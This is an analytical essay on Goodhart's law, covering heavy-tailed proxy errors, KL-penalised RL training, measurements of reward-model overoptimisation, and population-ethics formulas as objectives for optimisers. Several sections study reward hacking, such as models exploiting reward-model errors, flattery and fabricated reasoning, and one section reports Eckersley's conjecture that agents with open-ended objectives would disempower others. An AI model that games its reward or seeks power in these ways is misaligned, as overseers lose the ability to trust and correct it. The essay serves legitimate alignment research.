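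Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential with an average of 0.1. As selection gets stricter, the expected goal value of the selected options rises to about 0.9 and stays there. Once the threshold for goal plus error is above 1, every option needs some error to pass, and raising the threshold further cuts every option's chances by the same factor. The mix of selected options therefore stops changing, which is the weak form of the law. If the goal and error are both normal, the correlation between proxy and goal also shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the expected goal value keeps rising.

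If the error follows a power law instead, as in the 1/*x*³ example, the expected goal rises, falls sharply and ends at 0.5, where it would have been with no selection at all. This is the strong form. To see how the correlation can become negative, suppose that errors of at least *x* average 1.5*x*, and that the bar is at 10. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, so the options of this kind that clear the bar have an average error of 13.5 and an average score of 14.5. Options worth 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that clear the bar average 15. Among the winners, the worse options score higher. (The harm here consists of losing earlier gains, since the expected goal never drops below what a random choice would give.)

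A heavy tail in the error is less worrying if the goal has one too. When both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between score and goal among the top options approaches 1, so a very high score is excellent evidence that an option serves the goal. When the error has the much heavier tail, harder optimisation eventually does harm, but the harm can start late. In their example with a goal that has no upper limit, it began only when selection reached about one option in four million.

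Selecting strongly on a proxy can do harm even when the proxy correlates highly with the goal. For power-law errors and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are rough guides for one kind of error, and normally distributed errors allow far stricter selection.

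The paper's worst case drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. The error still averages zero and has the same variance whatever the goal's value, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection gets stricter, more of the selected options are these worse ones, and the goal's expected value falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to someone whose tastes shift towards what she has already seen. The measure underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8. The best version scored 56,539 on the goal, while the version with the highest measure scored 986, less than 2% of that. They say the example is too simple to be compelling evidence about practice, but a test on a fixed set of users would miss the problem here, because the system changes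 its users' tastes.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers often train a language model to write answers that score well on a reward model, a function learned from people's choices between answers. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model, proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions of answers. Ideally, a model that stays close to the original also writes answers that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that staying close is no safeguard if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

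Suppose the original model's answers earn a reward above *x* with probability 1/*x*³. A new model behaves the same, except that one answer in a hundred earns more than 1,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If instead one answer in 100,000 earns more than a million, the average again rises by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. So a model can have as high an average reward as we like with almost no KL penalty. If rewards had an exponential tail, exceeding *x* with probability *e*^−*x*, each change would produce a divergence of about 10.

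When true value is light-tailed, a model this close to the original can't be much better, so nearly all of its enormous reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, which is too strong a name, because training fails to raise true value but doesn't necessarily lower it.

They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a light tail but no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises expected true value without limit. Both results have counterparts for simple selection above a threshold, under slightly stronger assumptions about the tails, so neither result depends on the KL penalty.

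The catastrophic result shows that bad models exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might let true value grow as well. They are more pessimistic about training that caps the divergence, because once the reward is very large, making the extreme errors bigger raises it more than improving ordinary answers does. An upper limit on the reward prevents the problem but can cause another. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with a capped reward would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

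To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one to score 16,000 strings from a language model as well. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A separate search for high-scoring strings raised the reward only from about 0.3 to 2.2, using text that the language model would almost never write. Producing such a string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a divergence of about 13. These results are fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

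### One bad estimate in a sum

An aggregate adds up several estimates, so its error is the sum of their errors. If one of those errors has a much heavier tail than the rest, it will determine which option scores highest once there are enough options.

Suppose a town council scores plans by adding five estimated benefits. The plans' true values and the combined error in the first four estimates are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The fifth estimate, for tourism, is mostly guesswork, and the chance that it is too high by more than *x* is 1/*x*³. Among a thousand plans, the best true value is typically about 3.2 and the largest tourism error about 10. Among a million plans, these figures are about 4.9 and 100. The council therefore ends up choosing the plan with the most inflated tourism forecast, even though its score includes five benefits.

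Giving tourism a smaller weight only postpones the problem. With a tenth of the weight, the largest error in a million plans is still about 10, roughly twice the best true value. Comparing fewer plans helps, since among three plans the tourism errors will usually be close to 1.5. The council should also ask whether the benefit itself might be heavy-tailed. If a few plans would attract a hundred times as many tourists as the others, ignoring very high forecasts would rule out the best plans.

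### The reverse Goodhart problem

Maximising a proxy does not necessarily do harm just because the proxy is imperfect. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong points out that for any proxy *U* and true value *V*, we can define another possible true value, 2*U* − *V*. In ordinary cases *U* and *V* are about equal, so 2*U* − *V* is about equal to both. Wherever *V* is less than *U*, 2*U* − *V* exceeds *U* by the same amount.

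Suppose GDP is the proxy, human flourishing is the true value, and both are now 100. An odd function, twice GDP minus flourishing, is also 100. If maximising GDP raises it to 300 while flourishing drops to 80, the odd function rises to 520. Present evidence fits flourishing and the odd function equally well, so anyone who expects maximising GDP to do harm must already believe that human values resemble flourishing more than they resemble the odd function.

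In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong considers an agent that knows true value is *U* + *W*, where *U* is the proxy and *W* is an unknown correction, as likely to be any given function as that function's negative. The possible corrections cancel out on average, so an agent that knows only this about the proxy's error still does best by maximising *U*.

The conclusion changes if the agent also knows that maximising *U* would be worse than some default policy. It can then rule out every *W* that wouldn't fall by more than *U* rises when the agent switches from the default to maximising *U*. The remaining possibilities no longer cancel out, so the agent will generally do something other than maximise *U*. One commenter objects that this information rules out only one policy, so the agent could choose a very different one that also scores extremely well on *U* without knowing anything that counts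 against it.

The main reply to the reverse Goodhart argument is that people don't choose proxies in a way that makes the two functions equally plausible. They notice that *U* and *V* are correlated in familiar cases and start using *U*. A strong optimiser then moves into very different conditions, where the past correlation alone is no reason to expect *U* and *V* to stay correlated. GDP and "twice GDP minus flourishing" will stay correlated only because GDP is part of both. Another commenter compares choosing the odd function to drawing the bullseye after firing the shot.

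Armstrong answers that 2*U* − *V* is hardly more complicated than *V*, so complexity can't explain why we expect harm in one case and not the other. The reply seems right about typical proxies, but it shows less than people often think. If the correlation disappears, true value should drift towards whatever level is typical of the strange new conditions, which is a loss only if the present level is higher. Neth's balance condition, that the present is better than any world without the neglected value, supplies this premise. So Armstrong is right that expecting harm requires a substantive belief about our values and our situation, but that belief is often reasonable.

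He also gives a more natural example of reverse Goodhart, in which the true value is everyone's total welfare and the proxy is the welfare of the worst-off person. If the worst-off person's welfare rises without limit, everyone else's must too, so the total rises even faster. But when resources are limited, optimising the proxy can do harm. If Ann's welfare is 10 and Ben's is 2, a policy that changes these to 4 and 3 raises the lowest welfare from 2 to 3 but cuts the total from 12 to 7.

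### Measurements on learned reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how well reward models track true value when a language model is optimised against them. Because human judgements are expensive, they used the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

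The gold score rose and then fell. The best-of-*n* scores closely followed *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the reward model. By this formula, the score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The formula for reinforcement learning was *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which curves more gently. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still predicted the results at *n* = 60,000.

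Larger reward models and more data raised gold scores and reduced their decline. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance. Penalising the KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

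Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with such errors a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model trained on examples where longer answers are better might keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for many later failures, including flattery and fabricated reasoning.

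The decline also seems to conflict with the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found, since errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value should prevent it. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value. In their example, a proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad options but makes large, normally distributed errors about middling ones, worth between −1 and 1. Although the errors average zero at every level of true value, middling options eventually get almost all the highest scores, so the average value of the selected options can't rise much above 1, however strict the selection.

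These experiments define true value as the gold model's score, so they leave out any gap between what people choose and what they really want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can manipulate the reward model, which the systems they tested could not do.

More recent work has extended the results but has not removed the first limitation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a new formula that accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. They say performance levels off or falls past a certain point, so both the weak and the strong form of Goodhart's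 law remain possible. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an earlier finding that over-optimisation harmed a model with 6.9 billion parameters less than one with 1 billion when both were trained on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

### How often true value falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small artificial decision problems, such as finding a route across a grid, where they could calculate true value exactly. They drew a true reward and an unrelated one at random, then blended them in different proportions to get proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, true value fell at some point as optimisation pressure increased.

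This figure counts falls of any size and comes from random rewards, so it is not an estimate for the formulas people use. It is still evidence against the idea that optimising any imperfect proxy normally does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong form of the law is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. But while conditions such as light tails and independence are enough to guarantee a good outcome, an error that breaks them may still be harmless.

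Karwowski and colleagues explain the falls geometrically. We can picture each policy as a point on a map, with walls around the region of possible policies. If true value is how far east we are, and the proxy rewards going east and going north equally, the optimiser heads north-east, which improves both. Then it hits a wall that runs two steps north for every step west. Following the wall north still raises the proxy, because the two steps north outweigh the step west, but it lowers true value. A different wall might have done no harm. Each new wall changes the optimiser's direction, and the risk is greater when the proxy's direction is further from that of true value.

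This explanation leads to a stopping rule, which requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy's direction and the true one. The optimiser stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below its steepest possible gain multiplied by the sine of that bound. On the map, the proxy gains about 1.41 per unit of distance on open ground and 0.45 along the wall. With a bound of 45°, which is the true angle here, the threshold is 1, so the optimiser stops at the wall.

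In the experiments, the rule prevented a fall in true value every time, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of problem. The rule is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any true reward within the bound would start to fall, even if most others would still rise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Someone using the stopping rule doesn't need to find that point exactly, but does need to know roughly how wrong the proxy is. If the real angle is larger than the bound, true value can fall as far as it would have without the rule.

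## Total, average and critical-level formulas in population ethics

The failures described so far came from missing attributes, wrong weights and measurement errors, all of which better information could in principle fix. Population ethics is a harder test of a single utility function. Philosophers in this field usually assume they know exactly how well each person's life goes and that outcomes differ in no other way. They then ask which outcome is better when the outcomes contain different numbers of people. A ranking that answers this question is called a population axiology.

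Suppose a number gives the welfare of each whole life. A positive number means that the life is worth living, a negative number means that it is worse than no life at all, and 0 is neutral. Philosophers have concentrated on three formulas:

- **Total:** add up everyone's welfare.
- **Average:** divide the total by the number of people.
- **Critical level:** subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare, then add up the results. With a critical level of 1, a life at 3 adds 2 to the sum and a life at 0.5 lowers it by 0.5.

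If the number of people is fixed, all three formulas rank outcomes in the same order. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so it gives no reason to prefer one formula over the others. Most everyday decisions about who gets what also involve a fixed population, so the choice of formula doesn't affect them.

The choice of zero point also matters once the number of people can vary. Adding 5 to everyone's number does not change how outcomes are ranked for a fixed population, but when the population varies, moving the zero up by 1 turns the total formula into a critical-level formula. A person's preferences between gambles do not fix a zero, so it has to come from a judgement about which lives are worth living.

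### What the formulas prefer

Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Slightly more than ten trillion people with a welfare of 0.1 each have a slightly higher total, so the total formula ranks this larger population higher, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit described this result in 1984 and named it the repugnant conclusion.

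The average formula avoids the repugnant conclusion, since an average of 0.1 is far below 100. But suppose ten billion people at 100 already exist, and the choice is between adding one person at −100 and adding ten billion people at 50. The one person lowers the average by about 0.00000002, while the ten billion lower it to 75, so the average formula ranks adding the tormented person as better. Under this formula, even adding a million people at −99 to a world with one person at −100 counts as an improvement, because it raises the average.

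A critical level of 1 also ranks Parfit's huge population below the ten billion, since each life at 0.1 now counts as −0.9. But adding one person at −10 changes the sum by −11, while adding 100 people at 0.5 changes it by −50, so the formula implies that it is better to add the person who suffers. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and the average formula implies it too. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) points out that critical-level formulas have a worse implication. A million people at −100 add up to −101 million, so any population of more than 202 million people at 0.5 is worse than a million people in torment. A critical level also doesn't fully remove the repugnant conclusion, because lives at 1.1 count as 0.1 each, and enough of them outweigh the ten billion excellent lives.

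### What a maximiser would choose

An optimiser can choose only feasible outcomes, and the outcomes in these examples may not be feasible. Suppose a planner divides a million units of resources equally among as many people as she likes, and a person with *r* units has a welfare of 10 ln *r*. A person with one unit then has a welfare of 0, and each doubling of *r* adds about 6.9. The table shows what each formula selects and how much of the attainable value that choice achieves under three of the formulas.

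| Formula maximised | People | Welfare of each | Value by total | Value by critical level 10 | Value by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 368,000 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| Critical level 1 | 333,000 | 11 | 99.5% | 25% | 8% |
| Critical level 10 | 135,000 | 20 | 74% | 100% | 14% |
| Average | 1 | 138 | 0.004% | 0.009% | 100% |

The total formula doesn't select lives barely worth living here. About 990,000 people at 0.1 would total only 99,000, compared with 3.7 million for the formula's choice, because nearly all the resources would be used to bring people up to zero. The average formula gives all the resources to one person.

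The total formula behaves differently if a life needs very few resources to be worth living. Suppose welfare is √*r*, so that any resources at all are enough. Ten thousand people then have a welfare of 10 each, for a total of 100,000, while a hundred million people have 0.1 each, for a total of ten million. The total keeps rising as the planner adds people and gives each of them less, so she reaches the repugnant conclusion. Whether maximising total welfare leads there therefore depends on how many resources a minimally good life requires.

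Using the wrong formula can do slight or ruinous damage. A planner who uses a critical level of 1 when the total formula is correct loses half a per cent of the value. But if the correct critical level is 10, the total formula's choice is no better than an empty world, and if the correct level is higher than 10, that choice is worse than an empty world.

### Arrhenius's theorems

Huemer gives an argument, based on an earlier one of Parfit's, that seems to rule out any other formula that would avoid all of these results. World A contains a million people at 100. In world A+, the same people are at 101, and 99 million others live at 1. A+ seems better than A, since it improves the lives of the original million and the new people are glad to exist. In world Z, all 100 million people are at 3. Z seems better than A+, because its total and average are higher and it is more equal. If Z is better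 than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion on a small scale.

Huemer takes this as a proof that the repugnant conclusion is true. Others take it as a proof that our moral beliefs conflict, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has made the conflict precise in a series of impossibility theorems. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, restates the simplest of them. No ranking of populations can satisfy these four conditions, which apply when other things are equal:

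- **Quality:** there is some population, with everyone at the same very high welfare, that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition:** if we make existing people better off and add people whose lives are worth living, the outcome isn't worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** take any group of well-off people and any two lower levels of welfare. If enough other people live at the lower of those two levels, it would be at least as good for everyone, including the well-off, to live at the higher one.
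- **Egalitarian dominance:** if everyone in one population has the same welfare, and is better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the first population is better.

To see the conflict, suppose the population that satisfies the quality condition is a million people at 100. Raise them to 101 and add a very large group at 1. Dominance addition implies that the outcome isn't worse. Inequality aversion implies that, if the added group is large enough, having everyone at 2 is at least as good. Egalitarian dominance implies that having everyone at 3 is better still. So the huge population at 3 is better than the million people at 100. But 3 is a very low positive welfare, so the quality condition implies that the million people at 100 are at least as good.

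The total formula violates the quality condition. The average formula violates dominance addition, as do critical-level formulas with a high enough critical level, because adding people with low positive welfare can lower the score these formulas give a population. Hardly anyone wants to give up egalitarian dominance, which *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* describes as a very weak version of the idea that higher welfare makes a population better.

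Accepting the repugnant conclusion removes this conflict, but others remain. Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) replaces the quality condition with one only slightly stronger than avoiding the "very repugnant conclusion", which says that a world of people in torment plus enough people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a world of excellent lives. The total formula implies this too, since ten billion people at −100 plus slightly more than twenty trillion at 0.1 have a higher total than ten billion at 100. Someone who is comfortable with Parfit's example may find this one harder to accept.

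### Attempts to avoid the theorems

One idea is to mix the formulas, for instance by adding the total to some multiple of the average. Eckersley objects that no exchange rate between a total and an average makes conceptual sense. A rate that seems reasonable for today's population would let the total swamp the average if the population became much larger. Huemer shows that the mixture also implies the sadistic conclusion, however little weight the average gets. Suppose a thousand people live at 100, and the average gets a thousandth of the weight of the total. Adding one person at −0.01 leaves the average near 100. Adding a million people who share a total welfare of 0.01 lowers the average to about 0.1 and makes the total only 0.02 higher than adding the unhappy person would, so the formula ranks adding the unhappy person as better.

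Variable-value formulas give each extra life less value as the population grows, so they resemble the total formula in small populations and the average formula in large ones. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, within a wide class of these formulas, any that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic conclusion. These formulas also make the value of having a child depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were, which Parfit had thought absurd when he discussed the average formula.

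The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels give up transitivity, so that Z can be better than A+ and A+ better than A without Z being better than A. This blocks Huemer's proof, but no utility function can represent such a view. Giving up transitivity may not solve the underlying problem either, because Arrhenius's *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows how to prove the impossibility theorems without assuming that "better than" is transitive.

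*Population Ethics under Risk* mentions the hope that uncertainty about outcomes might help avoid the conflict between the four conditions, since a condition that applies to known outcomes may not apply when information is missing. But a ranking of risky options normally also covers options with certain outcomes, and the conditions still conflict for those.

### Eckersley's argument against certain objectives

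Eckersley uses the theorems to argue that powerful AI systems should not have a utility function in the strict mathematical sense. The systems he thinks should worry us include autonomous weapons and software that allocates doctors' time. Such systems affect who lives, for how long and how well. He thinks the theorems apply equally to measures that governments already use, such as the British health service's quality-adjusted life years, which score a treatment by the years of life it adds and how good those years are.

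Eckersley argues that any complete ranking of populations must violate at least one strong moral intuition. Learning the ranking from people's feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because people's choices between pairs of options contain the same conflicts. Designers could give up one of the intuitions, but Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement about which one. He also rejects the reply that today's systems make only small changes, because chains of small decisions can violate these intuitions too.

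Eckersley proposes two alternatives. The first is a partial ordering, in which the system sometimes treats two outcomes as incomparable. If the system declines to compare the million people at 100 with the huge population at 3, but accepts the other three comparisons in the proof, those three still imply that the huge population is better. Eckersley proves in general that the system must leave at least two of the comparisons undecided.

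The other alternative is to give each comparison a probability. The system might be 70% sure that one outcome is better and 30% sure that the other is. The true ranking must violate at least one of the four conditions, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. With *n* comparisons in the cycle, that minimum is 1/*n*. The system could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Or it could choose at random among actions that are sufficiently likely to be best.

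Eckersley also offers two conjectures. The first is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower other agents, since others might get in the way. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives won't do this unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. The second seems doubtful because money and control are useful for most objectives, so an agent that doesn't yet know what it should want may still have reason to acquire them.

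### From "no formula fits" to "do not maximise one"

The theorems prove that certain beliefs can't all be true. If a correct ranking exists, at least one of those beliefs is false, and maximising the correct ranking loses nothing even though it looks wrong to us. Eckersley's probabilities are compatible with this, since he says one way to justify them is to suppose that an unknown but correct complete ranking exists. In that case the theorems are evidence about our intuitions, not about the dangers of maximisation.

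If there is no correct complete ranking, a partial ordering describes value more accurately, but that doesn't make a system that uses one safer. Suppose the system treats the million people at 100 and the huge population at 3 as incomparable. It may then choose either, and if it picks at random, it will create the huge population half the time. It could ask a human supervisor instead, but Eckersley acknowledges that supervisors' choices contain the same conflicts. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, looked for a theorem that needs only weak assumptions about the ranking, so incomplete rankings are not automatically exempt from impossibility theorems.

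Uncertainty also helps only if the system handles it correctly. The most obvious method is to weight each formula's score by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a system gives the average formula a probability of 99% and the total formula 1%. Ten billion people at 100 then score about ten billion, of which the average formula contributes only 99. A population of 10.1 trillion at 0.1 scores about 10.1 billion, so the system ranks it higher, even though it treats the average formula as almost certainly right. This method produces another single function to maximise, and it leads to the repugnant conclusion again.

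There is a better argument for Eckersley's advice. We don't know which formula is correct, and in the planner's table the outcome that ranks highest by one formula could be worth almost nothing by another. The planner should therefore hesitate before putting all her resources into that outcome. A compromise, such as 135,000 people at 20, would achieve 74% of the attainable value by the total formula and all of it by the critical level of 10, though only 14% by the average formula. This argument depends on the size of the possible losses and doesn't need Arrhenius's theorems. Strong evidence for one formula would weaken it.

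### Three readings of the repugnant conclusion

The total formula seems to go wrong in Parfit's example, and this might be a case of extremal Goodhart. People learn that more welfare is better by comparing outcomes for roughly the same people, and in those cases the total, average and critical-level formulas agree. Parfit's example applies the total formula to populations a thousand times larger than any that has existed at once, where it could be wrong even if it fits the familiar cases perfectly.

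However, our intuitions come from the same familiar cases as the formula. If the formula is unreliable for ten trillion people, our intuition that its answer is wrong may be unreliable too.

Huemer thinks the intuition is mistaken. People may compare the two worlds by imagining which they would rather live in, which ignores how many people get to live at all. They can't picture the difference between a million and a billion. They also underestimate how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded in half fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. A life barely worth living is also hard to imagine accurately, so people may be picturing a life that is slightly bad.

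The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö also defends the repugnant conclusion. Huemer reports that Tännsjö has suggested that even privileged people in rich societies typically have lives only barely worth living, in which case the lives of the huge population might not be very different from ours. Tännsjö also proposes a way to correct for imagining ourselves in the happier world. In Parfit's example, we would compare the certainty of living at welfare level 0.1 with a slightly less than one in a thousand chance of living at level 100, and otherwise not existing.

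Twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Zuber, Venkatesh and Tännsjö, published the joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* in 2021. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense, and that a theory's other properties matter too. They don't endorse the conclusion or the total formula, and their reasons differ. Some doubt the intuition against the conclusion, and others think that "a life worth living" may not be well defined. The statement is good evidence that many experts no longer treat Parfit's example as decisive, but weaker evidence that the total formula is right.

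One argument in the statement is that formulas which seem to avoid the repugnant conclusion imply it once we count people who already exist or have existed. Suppose 100 billion people in the past had lives at −10. Adding ten billion people at 100 brings the average for everyone to exactly 0. Adding a hundred trillion people at 0.1 brings it to about 0.09, so the average formula ranks adding the barely worthwhile lives higher. If the conclusion counts against the total formula, it seems to count against the average formula too.

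In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, John Q (2023) rejects the question in a different way. He regards utility as a theoretical construct for comparing ways of distributing a community's resources, not a quantity in people's heads that anyone could measure and add up. If he is right, the totals in Parfit's example don't refer to anything. A defender of the total formula has to explain what the numbers measure and where zero is, and Harsanyi's theorem answers neither question.

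The remaining reading is that value is plural. This view is associated with the economist Tyler Cowen because of a 1996 article, which Zuber and colleagues cite for the related point that adding up benefits has counterintuitive results even when the number of people is fixed. If great art or deep friendship matters in ways that a welfare total doesn't capture, the total is a proxy for only a subset of what matters, and an optimiser that maximises it produces the huge population by sacrificing everything else. Parfit once proposed that losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if the change greatly benefits the people it affects on balance. Huemer objects that this would make letting a few people hear Mozart more important than feeding millions. It also requires a point at which no amount of a slightly lesser good, perhaps Haydn, could make up for losing a better one,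 perhaps Mozart.

The plural reading conflicts with Huemer's less than it might seem, because he claims only that the huge population is better with respect to welfare. He sets aside freedom, knowledge and justice, so someone could agree with him and still think the smaller population is better overall. But pluralism doesn't resolve the conflict between the four conditions, because the conditions apply to populations that are equal in every other way. A pluralist might reply that such equality is sometimes impossible, because a life that contains great friendships can't be barely worth living.

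We could try to tell these readings apart by changing one feature of the example at a time. A version with small numbers would compare one person at 100 with 1,001 people at 0.1. If people accept the total formula's answer here and reject it only for trillions, the problem lies in very large numbers, either because the formula stops working there or because people can't imagine them. Huemer reports a similar shift for a single life. Some people think that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, but a single second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. He concludes that people fail to grasp how long the mild pleasure would have to last to outweigh fifty years of ecstasy.

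If people still reject the total formula's answer with small numbers, we could vary what the poor lives contain. In one version, each person has decades of mild comfort and nothing more. In the other, each has a few hours of love and great music, and so little else that her lifetime welfare is the same. If people object only to the first version, they probably care about particular goods rather than the welfare level. To support the extremal Goodhart reading, we would also want an independent reason why the value of extra lives should change beyond some point. People's sense that the answer is wrong doesn't count as one, since Huemer's account predicts the same reaction.

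These tests show what produces the intuition, which is slightly different from showing whether it is true. They still matter for maximisation. If the total formula is unreliable only for enormous populations, a planner can use it for populations of familiar size. If Huemer is right, she can maximise it without losing any welfare value. If value is plural, she needs a function that includes the other values, or must accept that no single function will do.

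### Preferences made to order

Some people would count satisfied preferences to avoid deciding what makes a life good. This is attractive when the people already exist, because it defers to what they want. But an optimiser that can also decide who exists can raise its score by creating beings whose preferences are easy to satisfy.

Suppose a planner has 1,000 units of resources and scores a world by its number of satisfied preferences minus its number of unsatisfied ones. She can use 20 units to create a person with ten preferences, seven of which will be satisfied. Fifty such people would use all her resources and score 200. She can also use one unit to create a being whose only preference is to exist. A thousand of these beings would score 1,000, so she uses all her resources to create them.

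niplav (2023) gives a more realistic version. Suppose genetic editing, or a method of raising children, could produce people who strongly prefer to have been born. A formula that counts the preferences of possible people would recommend creating as many of them as possible. But these people might not enjoy their lives much. Among people today, wanting to be alive probably goes together with enjoying life, and niplav suggests that producing the wish directly would break that connection, as in causal Goodhart. Under stronger optimisation, the being that most prefers to exist might look nothing like a human, and niplav imagines a web of diamond the size of a bacterium.

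Even if the formula counts only preferences that exist now, satisfying them could still fill the universe with copies of one preference, because someone may already want as many copies of it as possible. This restriction also gives the planner a reason to freeze people's preferences, since a stable preference usually includes a preference for its own continuation. Freezing them conflicts with the idea that people should be able to reflect and change their minds. A formula that counted only frustrated preferences would remove the incentive to create easily satisfied beings, but it would rank an empty world as the best one.

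Defenders of preference satisfaction could say that a being that gets everything it wants has a good life, and that our objection is prejudice against unfamiliar lives. This reply is more persuasive for happy beings with simple tastes than for niplav's people, who want to exist but are not happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar danger, in which people who already have full lives could engineer their own and their children's preferences so that everyone is delighted with mediocre circumstances. The mistake would be very hard to notice because nobody would complain.

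### How much a future could lose

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a mistake about population ethics could make a future lose most of its possible value. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and mostly great if it has at least half. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go.

If the total formula is correct, a small population with excellent lives would have almost none of the value that a vast population could have had. A civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one twenty-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If a critical-level formula is correct, creating the vast population might be the mistake. Suppose a trillion digital beings each run for an hour, enjoy it and then shut down, with a lifetime welfare of 0.5 each. Their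 total value is half a trillion under the total formula, but −9.5 trillion under a critical-level formula with a critical level of 10.

Population ethics is only one of the factors they multiply together. With five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03, and even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only about 0.034.

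If value has an upper limit, a good enough civilisation might not need to fill the universe, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views of this kind are demanding in other ways. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which is enormous and may contain many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its value is roughly proportional to the resources we use. If the limit applies to humanity's own contribution, much depends on how we combine good and bad things. Suppose they count separately, each with its own limit, and one happy solar system gets halfway to the upper limit. One solar system's worth of suffering then gets halfway to the lower limit, so a universe of happy civilisations would fail to be mostly great if about one part in 10²² of it were bad.

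On this view, a mostly great future is much easier to reach if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit. But then a million galaxies of suffering and a million galaxies of happiness cancel out, and adding one more happy solar system makes the future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible, and so would many others. This is a weakness of one formula, though, and there may be a better way to combine good and bad under a limit.

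Their argument also leaves out anyone who thinks some futures are incomparable, because they consider only views that rank every pair of options and satisfy the expected-utility axioms. If neither the small population nor the vast one is better, it makes no sense to ask what share of the attainable value the small one achieves. Others may deny that anything is lost when happy people never exist, since this is worse for nobody. Huemer objects that this view implies there is nothing wrong with creating ten billion people in constant agony, provided that those who already exist benefit slightly.

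Even if their figures are right, most of them measure what Neth calls an ideal loss, the gap between an outcome and the best feasible one. A happy civilisation confined to the Milky Way could achieve one twenty-billionth of the possible value and still be far better than the world today. But if the critical level is 10, creating the digital beings makes the world worse than leaving it alone.

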